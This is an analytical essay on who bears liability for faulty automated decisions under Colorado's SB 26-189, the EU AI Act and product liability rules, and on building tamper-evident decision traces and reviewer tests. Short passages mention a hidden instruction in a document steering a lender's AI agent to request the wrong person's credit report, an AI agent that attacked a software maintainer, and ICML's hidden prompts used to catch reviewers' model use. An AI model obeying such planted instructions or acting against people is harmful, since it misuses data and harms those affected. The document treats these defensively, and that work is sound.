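Like the designers of those benchmarks, legislators must choose whether to hold responsible the party that introduced an error or the party that should have caught it. Colorado and the European Union both impose duties on each party, but they differ over who pays for the harm. Colorado divides the fault for a discriminatory decision between the developer and the deployer. The EU lets someone injured by a defective product claim full compensation from any company liable for it. Neither does much to compensate a borrower who loses a loan because of an ordinary mistake.

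### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado's first AI law, passed in 2024, never took effect. It would have required reasonable care, risk-management programmes and impact assessments, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*. xAI sued over the law, then joined the state's attorney general in asking a federal court to suspend enforcement, which the court did on 27 April 2026. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. The new law drops the algorithmic discrimination duties central to the lawsuit, which makes many of xAI's claims moot, according to the National Law Review.

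The replacement law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 about jobs, housing, education, lending, insurance, healthcare and essential government services. It mainly requires developers to inform deployers, and deployers to inform the people they make decisions about.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology that processes personal data and uses computation to produce a score, ranking, recommendation or similar output about someone. The technology doesn't have to use machine learning, so fixed rules like those in Michigan's MiDAS could count. But the duties apply only if the output *materially influences* the decision, meaning that it is more than a minor factor ("non-de minimis" in the law) and affects the outcome, for example by ranking people or limiting the options. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count.

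### Proving that a score mattered

The *SCHUFA* ruling left open the difficulty of showing how much a score mattered. Colorado puts that burden on the deployer. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) proposed to presume material influence whenever a tool scored or ranked someone, the decision-maker either saw the result or saw only what it had filtered, and her decision agreed with it. A recruiter who hires from the top of a ranked list would trigger the presumption, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*.

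The department also proposed two definitions of a minor factor. Under the first, a factor was minor only if its effect was trifling or incidental. Under the second, any factor that was not substantial was minor, and a score could count as minor if independent evidence played a significantly larger role. The department chose the second for its October draft. That choice could matter to the applicant whose bank gave a credit score only a tenth of the available points, but who would have passed if the score had been right. Her bank could argue that nine-tenths of its assessment came from elsewhere, and she could answer that the score still decided her case.

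Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected to the presumption in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026). He argued that it confuses correlation with causation, because a recruiter who independently reaches the same conclusion as the software will trigger it. That is true, but the presumption only determines who has to produce evidence, and the employer has the records.

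Staney (2026) reports in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* that the attorney general adopted the final rules on 19 November. On Staney's reading, the presumption now applies as soon as a recruiter sees a score. To rebut it, the employer needs evidence of what else the recruiter looked at, how much time she had and whether she had the authority to disagree. An employer whose recruiters spent as little time as Cigna's doctors allegedly did would struggle to provide that evidence.

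The test is harder to apply when more than one factor was enough to produce the decision. The October draft let a deployer rebut the presumption by showing that it had consistently applied a fixed cut-off. The lender in the loan example could then argue that its rule about moving house had decided the case, whatever the model recommended. But if a computer applies that rule to personal data, the rule itself seems to be covered technology, and the lender would still owe the applicant a notice. Crenshaw wants the state to exclude fixed cut-offs from the law. The law would then cover neither the rule, because it is a fixed cut-off, nor the model, because the rule had already decided the case.

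### What a component maker must know

The law counts a company as a developer if it makes a component designed or marketed for use in a covered system. The vendor of the credit score therefore has duties of its own, even though it never refuses anyone a loan. It must give the lender:

- the intended uses and known harmful uses;
- the categories of training data, as far as it knows them;
- the known limitations and risks;
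- instructions for monitoring and human review;
- the information the lender needs for its notices to applicants.

A component maker has no such duties if someone built its component into a covered system without its *actual knowledge*. This protects a firm that sells an address-matching tool to a software company and never learns that the tool now helps to score borrowers. It also gives the firm a reason not to ask how its tool is used. A test of what the firm should have known would have removed that incentive and matched Thompson's view that ignorance is often a weak excuse. Under the present wording, a customer could probably give the firm actual knowledge by telling it in writing how the component will be used.

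The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) defined a "midstream developer" as one that builds someone else's covered component into its own product. Such a company would have to make reasonable efforts to get the component's documentation and pass it on to its customers. That would help with the limited view of the supply chain that Hopkins, Cen and colleagues describe, though the documentation would contain only what the original developer knew and wrote down.

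The legislature gave less thought to vendors that run the software themselves. If a staffing agency scores candidates and an employer relies on the scores, either could reasonably be the one to notify rejected candidates. The Colorado Department of Law acknowledged in August that the act does not explicitly address this arrangement, and asked the public which of the two should have the deployer's duties.

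### The notice after a refusal

Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the deployer must describe in plain language what it decided and what role the technology played. It must also explain the person's rights and offer a simple way to find out the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of the personal data used. The deployer has to provide these details only to the extent that the developer has supplied them. A lender can use its federal notice to meet these requirements if it adds the missing information.

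The August draft went further by requiring disclosure of the principal reasons, any score that contributed to them and the role of any human reviewer. In one of its examples, an employer tells an unsuccessful candidate that it gave an automated score the same weight as its interviewers' scores. A deployer that could not explain how the technology influenced the decision would break the rules. The CFPB took a similar position on lenders before it withdrew its guidance. Many job applicants would gain more from this than borrowers would, because these applicants have no general federal right to reasons.

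Businesses objected most to the rules on tracing data. The October draft required deployers to name each source, including data brokers and social media companies, and presumed that deployers knew where their vendors got the data. Crenshaw called this infeasible for companies with complicated supply chains and wanted them to disclose only categories of sources. But an applicant who learns that her data came from "public records" doesn't know which record to correct. As a fallback, Crenshaw accepted naming the company that supplied the data directly, which would tell the applicant whom to ask first.

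The right to correct data doesn't cover opinions, predictions or scores. The applicant can dispute a missed payment that never happened, but if the vendor's records are accurate and its model still misjudged her, she has nothing to correct and has to ask for a human review.

### Four conditions for a real review

After an adverse decision, a person can ask for *meaningful human review*, which the deployer must provide as far as this is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have the authority to approve, change or override the decision. In addition, she must:

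1. consider the relevant primary evidence that is available;
2. have training for the review;
3. not default to the system's output;
4. have enough information to understand the output's purpose, limitations, types of input and main factors.

Crenshaw told the state that the law requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override, a reading that leaves out most of this list. The underwriter in the loan example would fail the fourth condition because she can't see how the vendor produced the score. She would probably also fail the first, since her file contains little beyond the score and the model's recommendation.

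Her original signature would still be lawful, because Colorado requires a meaningful review only after a lender refuses someone, and only on request. As with health insurance appeals, the protection helps only people who know about it and have the energy to use it.

The August draft added safeguards against some of the failures found in experiments and lawsuits. Where feasible, the reviewer would be someone other than the person who made the original decision. The reviewer could not have help from automated tools, and the company would have to protect her from retaliation and from managers who tried to steer the result. It would also have to record when she did the review, what evidence she had and why she reached her conclusion.

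One of the draft's examples undercuts these safeguards. In it, a shop's software refuses a customer a credit card because her credit score is below the threshold. The reviewer confirms that the software worked properly and upholds the refusal without looking at the underlying evidence. If the vendor had miscalculated the score, the reviewer would repeat the mistake. The example also fits poorly with the act, which requires reviewers to consider the relevant evidence available.

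Deployers must keep compliance records for at least three years after a decision, and developers must keep theirs for three years after creating them. The act mentions version numbers and change logs, but does not expressly require anyone to store what each component received and produced in a particular case. A deployer could keep its model's version number and still be unable to reconstruct why the model rejected someone.

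### Fraud, money laundering and health insurance

The act exempts activities related to preventing fraud and money laundering. A bank could therefore use a pipeline like the one Chaughule and colleagues audited without having to give its customers a notice or a review. The exemption has some justification, since warning a suspected money launderer could ruin an investigation. But a customer whose account the bank closes because of a mistaken flag needs an explanation as much as a rejected borrower does.

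The exemption is less clear when a lender adds a fraud score to its credit assessment, because the lender is using fraud-prevention technology to decide whether to lend. Similarly, the act covers public benefits, but an agency might claim the exemption for a system like MiDAS because it exists to detect fraud. Courts could read the exemption more narrowly, since it mentions monitoring and reporting controls "required under state or federal law". If they apply those words to fraud prevention as a whole, voluntary fraud scores would not be exempt, but an agency with a legal duty to look for fraud could still claim the exemption.

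Health insurers such as Cigna are mostly exempt from the notice and review requirements, except for decisions about their own employees. The exemption covers health plans and other organisations subject to HIPAA, the federal health privacy law.

### How Colorado divides the fault

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Companies normally get 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. This grace period expires in 2030. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. In October the state promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw considered that promise too vague to plan around. Consumer groups including EPIC wanted stronger rules.

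A person who suffers discrimination can still sue under Colorado's existing laws. Under the act, both developers and deployers may be liable, and courts must divide fault between them according to their relative responsibility for the violation. The act also preserves the ordinary rules for adding parties to a lawsuit, so someone who has sued only a lender can ask to add the lender's vendor.

Suppose a court awards a rejected borrower $100,000 for discrimination and finds the vendor 60% at fault and the lender 40%. Colorado law generally makes each pay only its own share, and the new act doesn't change that. If the vendor has gone bankrupt, the borrower may collect only $40,000. As in *Benavides*, the victim bears the risk that one of the responsible parties can't pay.

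The developer is liable only if its system materially influenced the decision and the deployer used it in a way the developer had intended, marketed or agreed to. If a lender refuses loans using a tool sold for marketing, the developer does not share the liability. A clear statement of the intended uses in the developer's documentation therefore also limits what the developer might have to pay for.

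Companies can't easily undo this division by contract. Vendors often have customers sign *indemnity* clauses, in which one side promises to cover the other's legal liability. The act voids any such clause that would make one side pay for discrimination caused by the other's acts or omissions. Without this provision, a vendor with enough bargaining power could make every lender pay the vendor's share, and would have less reason to test its product. Both sides can still buy insurance.

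These provisions could spare a Colorado plaintiff part of the argument in the Workday case about whether a vendor is an employer's agent, because the act expressly names developers as possible defendants. A vendor could reply that the legislature only meant to divide liability that other laws already created, and the act's repeated references to "existing law" give that reply some support.

The division of fault applies only to discrimination. A borrower denied a loan because of a random error in the score gets a notice and perhaps a review, but the act gives her no right to damages.

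### One hiring chain under two state laws

California regulates automated decisions through its privacy law. Companies must comply with the new rules from 1 January 2027, the same day Colorado's act takes effect. California's rules cover only businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue, while Colorado's apply to organisations of any size, including nonprofits.

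The main difference is the role of the human reviewer. California covers technology that replaces human decision-making or "substantially replaces" it, meaning that the business decides without human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that a reviewer counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision.

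A large employer that hires in Colorado and the European Union might use software that scores 200 applicants for a job and automatically rejects the 120 who score below 60. Both laws cover this arrangement.

The employer then adds a trained recruiter, who reads every score and CV and can advance anyone. She advances six of the 120 low scorers and 68 of the 80 high scorers. She rejects nearly all the applicants who scored 58 and advances most of those who scored 62, though their CVs are very similar.

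In California, the recruiter's involvement probably takes the software outside the rules, so the employer would not have to give applicants advance notice of the technology or a way to opt out. In Colorado, the presumption applies because the recruiter saw the scores before she decided, and the jump around 60 makes it hard for the employer to argue that the scores were a minor factor. The employer would owe notices to at least the 114 low-scoring applicants she rejected.

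The wording of the presumption matters for the 12 rejected high scorers. Under the August draft, the presumption didn't apply to them because the recruiter had disagreed with the software. If it applies whenever the recruiter has seen the score, as Staney reads the final rule, they could be entitled to notices too, unless the employer proves that something else decided their cases.

| How the employer decides | California | Colorado |
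|---|---|---|
| Software rejects low scorers | Covered | Covered |
| Recruiter confirms the rejections without reading the CVs | Covered | Covered |
| Recruiter reads scores and CVs but nearly always follows the scores | Probably not covered | Covered |
| Recruiter decides from the CVs before seeing any scores | Not covered | Probably not covered |

California's test excludes the most obvious cases of people who review in name only, but it depends on what the recruiter knows, reads and is allowed to do. Experiments by Wilson and colleagues showed that people can read the CVs, have full authority and still follow biased recommendations most of the time. Colorado's test addresses this problem more directly because it also considers how much the system's output affected the result.

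The gap could be smaller in practice. The definition the department chose lists independent review of other information, authority to decide and knowledge of the subject among the evidence that a score was a minor factor. That closely resembles California's list. If the attorney general accepts a job description and a training certificate as proof, the recruiter's role could put the software outside Colorado's law as well. Comparing similar applicants on either side of the cut-off would be much better evidence.

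Zweifel-Keegan notes that even where California's rules apply, employers don't have to offer an opt-out from hiring tools that assess only an applicant's ability to do the job and that don't unlawfully discriminate.

### The EU AI Act's division of duties

The EU's AI Act places stricter duties on *high-risk* systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, screen job applicants or determine eligibility for public benefits. Like Colorado's law, it exempts systems that detect financial fraud. It also doesn't classify a system on the high-risk list as high-risk if the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision. But this second exception never applies to a system that profiles people, so a credit-scoring system remains high-risk no matter how many people review its output.

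The Act divides most duties between the *provider*, its term for the developer, and the deployer.

| Subject | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Builds the system to record events automatically; keeps logs under its control for at least six months | Keeps logs under its control for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Designs the system so that a person can understand, override and stop it | Assigns people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
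| Use | Supplies instructions, including known risks and how to interpret the output | Follows the instructions, monitors the system and reports serious incidents |
| Explanation | Designs the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret | Tells people that it uses the system; on request, explains the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

A company can have both sets of duties. The lender in the loan example built its own model and uses it under its own name, so it is both provider and deployer. A deployer also becomes a provider if it substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system, or changes the purpose of someone else's system so that the system becomes high-risk. The original provider must then cooperate with the new provider and give it the necessary information, unless the original provider had clearly ruled out such a change.

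Suppliers further up the chain have a narrower duty. A company that supplies a component for a high-risk system must sign a written agreement with the provider that sets out the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. Most free and open-source components are exempt. The agreement is stronger than Colorado's exchange of documents in one respect, because it covers the technical access a provider may need to test a component. But the applicant isn't a party to the agreement and can't enforce it.

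The Act deals more directly with automation bias than most laws. Providers must design systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output. Awareness is a modest goal, since professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment who had been warned still followed a biased AI as closely as a fair one. The requirement to give overseers authority and support is more useful because deployers must change somebody's job to meet it.

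The right to an explanation applies even if a person made the final decision, unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, which is limited to solely automated decisions. The applicant would therefore still be entitled to an explanation from the lender despite the underwriter's signature. But the lender may know little about how the vendor calculated the score. The right also does not apply where other EU law already provides it.

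Six months is a short time to keep logs, because an applicant may not suspect the software until a newspaper reports on it. For one of the Cigna plaintiffs, that was seven years after his denial. Other laws may require a bank to keep its records longer, but a small employer could lawfully delete the only record of how its software had ranked someone after six months.

None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as credit and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. The right to an explanation depends on the same high-risk classification, so it will probably have little effect before then. Systems already on the market by the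 relevant date generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, which gives vendors a reason to release products early and avoid redesigning them.

Regulators will be able to fine companies that break these rules up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small firms. The Act does not give the injured person a right to compensation, so she has to claim it under another law.

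### Product liability without proof of fault

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive and makes clear that strict liability for defective products extends to software, including AI.

A component's maker is also liable if the component made the whole product defective and the manufacturer had agreed to include it. Components include software and some digital services, such as the traffic data a navigation system depends on. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any one of them.

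Under the EU directive, a third party's carelessness doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. In *Benavides*, the driver's share of the fault left Tesla owing only a third of the $129 million in compensation. Under the directive, the victims could have claimed all of it from Tesla if a court found the car defective. Tesla would then have had to try to recover $86.43 million from the driver, who probably couldn't have paid it. The directive does not provide for punitive damages, so Tesla would still have owed much less than it does under the Florida verdict.

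When a court decides whether a product is defective, the directive also requires it to consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after the sale. A manufacturer can't escape liability merely because the defect appeared later, if the cause was software or an update still under its control. The maker of Matthias's self-adjusting lift could not avoid liability for an injury just by showing that the lift had changed its own settings. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as those from a meeting someone missed because of the lift.

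### Evidence and presumptions

The injured person must normally prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. With AI, the manufacturer usually has most of the evidence. Once she has presented enough to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence while protecting its trade secrets. The manufacturer can also request evidence from her.

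The court must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to comply, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the claimant has established the defect and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage.

A further presumption applies in very complex cases. If she still faces excessive difficulties after disclosure, she only has to show that a defect, or its causal role, is likely. The court must then presume whichever of these she can't prove. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

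If a self-driving car hit a pedestrian after its software repeatedly changed how it classified her, as Uber's did with Elaine Herzberg, she might not be able to prove which line of code delayed the braking. She could ask for the logs. If they were too complex to settle the matter, expert evidence that the changing classifications had probably delayed the braking might be enough. The carmaker would then have to show that something else was responsible. Companies therefore have a reason to keep good logs, since missing records can hurt the party that should have had them.

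### Why a refused loan falls outside

The directive provides compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. A refused loan is none of these, and the preamble states that purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves lead to liability.

Even a borrower who developed clinical depression after losing her home would face other obstacles to a claim. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a credit score can be inaccurate without being unsafe in that sense. The score also may not count as a product, because the directive covers software but not information as such. In a 2021 case under the old directive, the Court of Justice held that printing bad health advice didn't make a newspaper a defective product. An agency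 that runs its own model and sends a bank a number could argue that it has supplied only information.

She would have to rely on other laws. The GDPR allows compensation for unlawful processing of personal data, which is how the claimant in Bamberg won €1,000. Discrimination law applies if the refusal was connected to a protected characteristic. Otherwise, she would have to sue under national law and usually prove that the lender or vendor was at fault and that its fault caused her loss.

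### The liability directive that never passed

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make such claims easier to prove. It would have applied to fault-based claims under national law, including claims for financial loss or discrimination where national law allowed them. It would not have created a new right to compensation or removed the need to prove fault.

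A court could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence. If the company refused, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. The claimant could also have relied on a presumption that the company's fault had caused the AI's output if she established the fault, showed that it had probably influenced the output and proved that the output had caused her loss.

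Suppose the vendor had trained its model on poor data, in breach of the AI Act. The applicant would not have had to trace the wrong score to particular training records, because the court could have presumed the connection. But she would still have had to prove that the score caused the refusal. If the lender's rule about moving house would have excluded her anyway, the presumption would not have helped her.

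The lender could also have argued that the directive didn't apply because the underwriter had signed the refusal, even if she had followed the model in 96% of cases. According to the proposal's preamble, the directive did not need to cover harm caused by a human decision when the AI had only provided information or advice, because tracing the harm to a person's act would be no harder than usual. That reasoning fails for a nominal reviewer, because tracing the refusal to her signature is easy but explains very little.

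The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament responsible for the file, opposed the decision. Critics of the proposal had argued that the AI Act and the new product liability rules were enough. They may be enough for an injured pedestrian, but a wrongly refused borrower with no discrimination or data protection claim still has to prove fault and causation under national law, without the disclosure rules and presumptions that the pedestrian will have.

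## Designing decisions that can be traced

A lender can comply with record-keeping laws such as Colorado's and still be unable to reconstruct how it refused a loan. To reconstruct the decision, it needs a *trace*, a stored record of what each component received and produced in that case. The lender in the loan example could create one without replacing its vendor, model or underwriter, though it would have to change how all three work.

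*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists what an investigator needs to establish about an AI agent's action: what happened, in what context, whether it broke a rule, who was responsible and whether the evidence is trustworthy. The paper also proves that if a rule depends on a field nobody recorded, no amount of other logging can show whether anyone broke the rule. For example, if the lender requires underwriters to read an applicant's documents before seeing the applicant's score, and the log shows that an underwriter opened both but gives no times, nobody can check whether the underwriter complied.

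### Redesigning the loan decision

Brännström and colleagues suggest starting with the questions that people in each role are entitled to ask. The applicant wants to know which fact counted against her. The underwriter wants to know what the score is based on, and an investigator wants to know what would have changed the result. To answer them, the lender could reorganise the decision as follows:

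1. The vendor sends its model's version and main reasons with each score, along with the source of every record behind those reasons.
2. The lender's system stores exactly what its own model and rules received and produced, including rules that did not apply.
3. The underwriter reads the application and documents, then records a first judgment and her reasons. The system hides the score until she has done so.
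4. The system displays the score, the vendor's reasons and the model's recommendation, and logs what was on her screen and for how long. She records a final judgment and explains any change.
5. A named manager owns the decision, which means answering questions about it, reopening it if necessary and fixing whatever went wrong.

Storing a rule's result even when the rule did nothing can help establish how responsible each component was for a decision. The money-laundering pipeline stored its gate's result only when the gate fired, so Chaughule and colleagues could sometimes give only a range for a component's responsibility.

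The owner should be a manager because the underwriter controls neither the vendor's contract nor the size of her queue. Naming the underwriter as owner would build in a moral crumple zone, since she would take the blame for failures she had little power to prevent.

### A sample trace

Suppose a woman applies to borrow €8,000. Someone else with the same name and date of birth has defaulted on a loan, and a data supplier has attached that default to her file.

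| Time | Component or person | Received | Produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:02:14 | Vendor's score, version 7.1 | Supplier's payment file with one default, matched on name and date of birth; address differs | Score of 31 out of 100; default flag; main reason "recent default" |
| 09:02:15 | Lender's model, version 3.2 | Score, default flag, income, loan size | 530 points; recommends refusal (cut-off 600) |
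| 09:02:15 | Rule on frequent moves, version 1.0 | Address history | Does not apply |
| 10:15:20 | Underwriter, first judgment | Application and bank statements, open for 3 minutes 50 seconds | Approve: "Steady income, every payment made" |
| 10:15:55 | Underwriter, final judgment | Score, "recent default" and recommendation, on screen for 35 seconds | Refuse: "Default on file" |
| 10:16:10 | Letter system | Final judgment | Refusal letter; owner is the head of consumer lending |

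An investigator can work backwards from the letter. The underwriter changed her mind after seeing the score and gave the default as her reason. The vendor's entry shows that the default came from a file with a different address, and the applicant confirms that she never had the loan.

The investigator then reruns the lender's model with corrected inputs. The applicant earned 470 points for everything except the score and the default flag. The wrong score added 60 points, and a correct one would have added 120. A clean payment record is worth another 50.

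| What the investigator corrects | Points | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 470 + 60 + 0 = 530 | Refuse |
| The score only | 470 + 120 + 0 = 590 | Refuse |
| The default flag only | 470 + 60 + 50 = 580 | Refuse |
| The supplier's record, which changes both | 470 + 120 + 50 = 640 | Approve |

Someone who tested the score and the flag separately might wrongly conclude that neither mattered. The trace links both to the same default, so the investigator knows to correct that default, which turns out to be a but-for cause of the recommendation.

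The underwriter was also a cause, since the applicant would have had her loan if the first judgment had stood. How much to blame the underwriter depends on what was on her screen. She had bank statements that showed no missed payments, but the screen displayed "recent default" without mentioning the different address. The vendor had that information but didn't pass it on in a form she could see.

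The investigator can also search forwards for every other applicant whose refusal relied on a default matched without an address, including those who never complained.

### Provenance records

Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) proposed this kind of tracing in *Decision Provenance*. Provenance is a record of where data came from and what happened to it. They wanted organisations to record the chain of inputs that leads to a decision and the effects that follow, even when the chain crosses company boundaries.

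Companies can only join their records if they describe them in the same way. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published a common vocabulary called PROV, set out by Moreau and Missier (2013), in *PROV-DM*. It has three basic types. An *entity* is a thing, such as the default record or the score. An *activity* uses or produces entities, as the vendor's calculation does. An *agent* bears some responsibility for them, and can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software. The links between them can state, for example, that:

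- the vendor's calculation *used* the default record and *generated* the score;
- the refusal *derives from* the score;
- the underwriter *acted on behalf of* the lender.

Under PROV's definition of delegation, the lender "retains some responsibility for the outcome of the delegated work". This label keeps the lender in the record when somebody else signs, but it is part of a data model and has no legal force.

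PROV also distinguishes use from derivation. If a painter mixes a colour but never applies it, the painting doesn't derive from that paint. Likewise, an underwriter may open a score that doesn't affect her decision. Software can log that she opened it, but showing that a decision depended on a score requires a replay or an experiment.

In *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design* (2022), Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues applied PROV to a scenario in which a bank refused an applicant a credit card, based partly on a credit agency's report. A credit agency helped them design the scenario, but they simulated the bank's decisions because they could not use real applicants' data. Their software turned the bank's logs into a provenance graph, searched it for the credit records behind the refusal, and inserted them into prepared sentences. An applicant might read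 that her salary and a late payment had affected her score, with a reference to each record. The researchers avoided generative AI because it can invent facts, which would be unacceptable in a legally required explanation.

The credit card scenario needed 34 sentences and took about 30 person-days, including some of the work of building the software. A second scenario, about school places, reused that software and took about two hours per sentence. Neither figure includes connecting the software to a working bank, which could take far more work. The engineers sometimes found that a sentence needed data the trace had not captured, and had to change the trace. A lender could avoid some of this rework by drafting its explanations before it decides what to log.

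PROV-AGENT, a 2025 extension described in *Operational Identity* (2026), adds AI agents' prompts, responses and decisions to the standard.

### Making changes visible

A trace is weak evidence if the lender can edit it undetected after a complaint. Software can expose such edits with a *hash*, a short value computed from data that changes when the data changes. If every log entry includes the hash of the previous one, an edited entry will no longer match the hash stored in the next. Nian and colleagues rank this above a log that only stops people from deleting entries, and below one with digital signatures, which outsiders can check themselves.

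The lender could still rewrite the whole chain from the altered entry onwards and sign it again. To prevent that, it can send the latest hash to an outside auditor every day. Web browsers rely on a public system of this type, Certificate Transparency, to expose improperly issued security certificates. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) notes that Certificate Transparency uses *Merkle trees*, which combine many hashes into one. A Merkle tree would let the lender prove that an applicant's entry is in the log without revealing anyone else's.

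Checking and recording an AI agent's actions adds little delay. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, software that checks each action before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained record of it. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per action and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless actions. It recorded which agent had acted, but not the full chain of people and agents that led to the action. Of the approaches the paper surveys, only two protected their records against undetected changes.

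These methods protect an entry only after it has been recorded. If the system logs that the underwriter read the bank statements when she had only left them open, signing the entry will preserve the error.

Reconstructing a trace afterwards is much less reliable than keeping one. Nian and colleagues tested a method that hides statistical signals in AI agents' text so that an auditor can later tell which agent wrote what. The method correctly attributed 82% to 87% of the text fragments in its main tests. When the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, correct attribution fell to between 21% and 25%.

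### Replaying a case

The investigator in the example could rerun the lender's model because the lender had kept version 3.2 and its exact inputs. If the lender or vendor deletes old versions, an investigator can only test a different version from the one that made the decision.

Replays are harder with language models, which can give different answers to the same input. When Chaughule and colleagues ran the same model on the same inputs on two machines, its verdicts matched in 97.5% of 479 pairs. An investigator should therefore run each version many times. If the model refuses the applicant in 19 of 20 runs with the wrong default and 2 of 20 without it, the default almost certainly mattered. The investigator would learn very little from refusal counts of 11 and 9.

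The result of a replay without the score also depends on what replaces the score. Depending on the replacement value, the model could treat the applicant as average or as a high risk, so the investigator should report that value along with the result.

### Identifying an AI agent and its authority

Suppose the lender uses an AI agent to collect documents and request the score. The vendor needs to know who sent the agent and what it may do. The lender could give the agent a signed digital permit to request one credit report for one applicant before five o'clock. The vendor would check the permit and store a copy with the request. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that agents also sign each action with a key tied to their own identifier.

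In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked the public how to link an AI agent's actions to the human who authorised them, and whether an agent should keep one identity or get a new one for each task. Its paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposed adapting existing standards such as OAuth, which lets one program use another on someone's behalf. The project concentrates on agents inside organisations and leaves untrusted outside agents for later, so it would not have helped anyone find the person running the OpenClaw agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer.

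In October, NIST published the second post in a series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). In November, engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force discussed how to trace agents' delegated authority. Flanagan (2026), who attended these sessions, asked in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* what agent identifiers mean for the people the agents represent. An identifier that follows an agent everywhere could also reveal where the agent's owner shops or borrows.

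Businesses are moving ahead before these standards are finished. Visa announced live purchases by agents in July 2026 (Birch, *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, 2026). The body behind the international register of company identifiers has proposed using verified company identities for agents that make payments (McConvey, *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent*, 2026). Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for secure logins, wants cryptographic proof of what a person authorised and within what limits (World Economic Forum, *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards*, 2026).

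Valid credentials don't show that an agent did what its owner wanted. If a hidden instruction in a document causes the lender's agent to request the wrong person's report, the agent will sign that request with the same key it uses for legitimate ones.

When several agents work together, someone also has to combine their records. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives this job to whoever coordinates the agents. In the loan chain, that would be the lender.

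### Testing the underwriter

The lender can compare its underwriter's first and final judgments, though it can't rerun her decision. Suppose two underwriters each have 200 cases in which they first wanted to approve the applicant but the score then pointed to refusal. Independent experts later decide that the score was right in half of them.

| | Switched to refusal when the score was right | Switched when the score was wrong |
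|---|---|---|
| Underwriter A | 90 of 100 | 85 of 100 |
| Underwriter B | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 |

Underwriter A mostly follows the score, while B can usually tell a good score from a bad one. The comparison works only if the first judgment is independent. An underwriter in a hurry may type "approve" every time to reveal the score, and a colleague who has already seen the score may have left clues in the file, as the investigator agent did in the money-laundering pipeline.

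The lender can also plant errors, as airports do when they add images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. It would add invented applicants to the queue, each with a known mistake in the file, and block any letters to them. Underwriters should know that such tests happen, but not which files are fake.

Suppose an underwriter catches none of 100 planted errors. Her true catch rate *p* could still be slightly above zero. The chance of missing all 100 is (1 − *p*)<sup>100</sup>, and this equals 5% when

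*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/100</sup> ≈ 0.03.

The 95% upper bound on her catch rate is therefore about 3%. Even at that rate, she would correct only one or two of the 47.5 mistaken refusals in the original loan example. A smaller test would give a much less precise estimate of her catch rate.

| Planted errors, none caught | 95% upper bound on catch rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
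| 300 | 1% |

If she caught 60 of the 100 instead, the 95% range would be roughly 50% to 69%. An underwriter who handles 80 files a day, two of them planted, would take 50 working days to complete the test.

These figures apply only to errors like the planted ones, so a test full of obvious typing mistakes would reveal little about mismatched defaults. The lender should also count how many correct decisions she overturns.

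Planting two kinds of error can help the lender explain a poor result. In half the files, the applicant's documents would contradict the score, while in the other half nothing the underwriter could see would reveal the mistake. If she catches 40 of 50 in the first group and none in the second, she needs better information. If she catches none in either group, the lender should look at her time, her authority and how closely she reads.

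A 2026 test at the machine learning conference ICML illustrates another limit. Ye describes how the conference used hidden prompts to identify peer reviewers who had used language models against its rules, then rejected hundreds of submissions over apparent violations. The test detected AI use, but it could not show whether a reviewer understood the criticisms in the review and could defend them.

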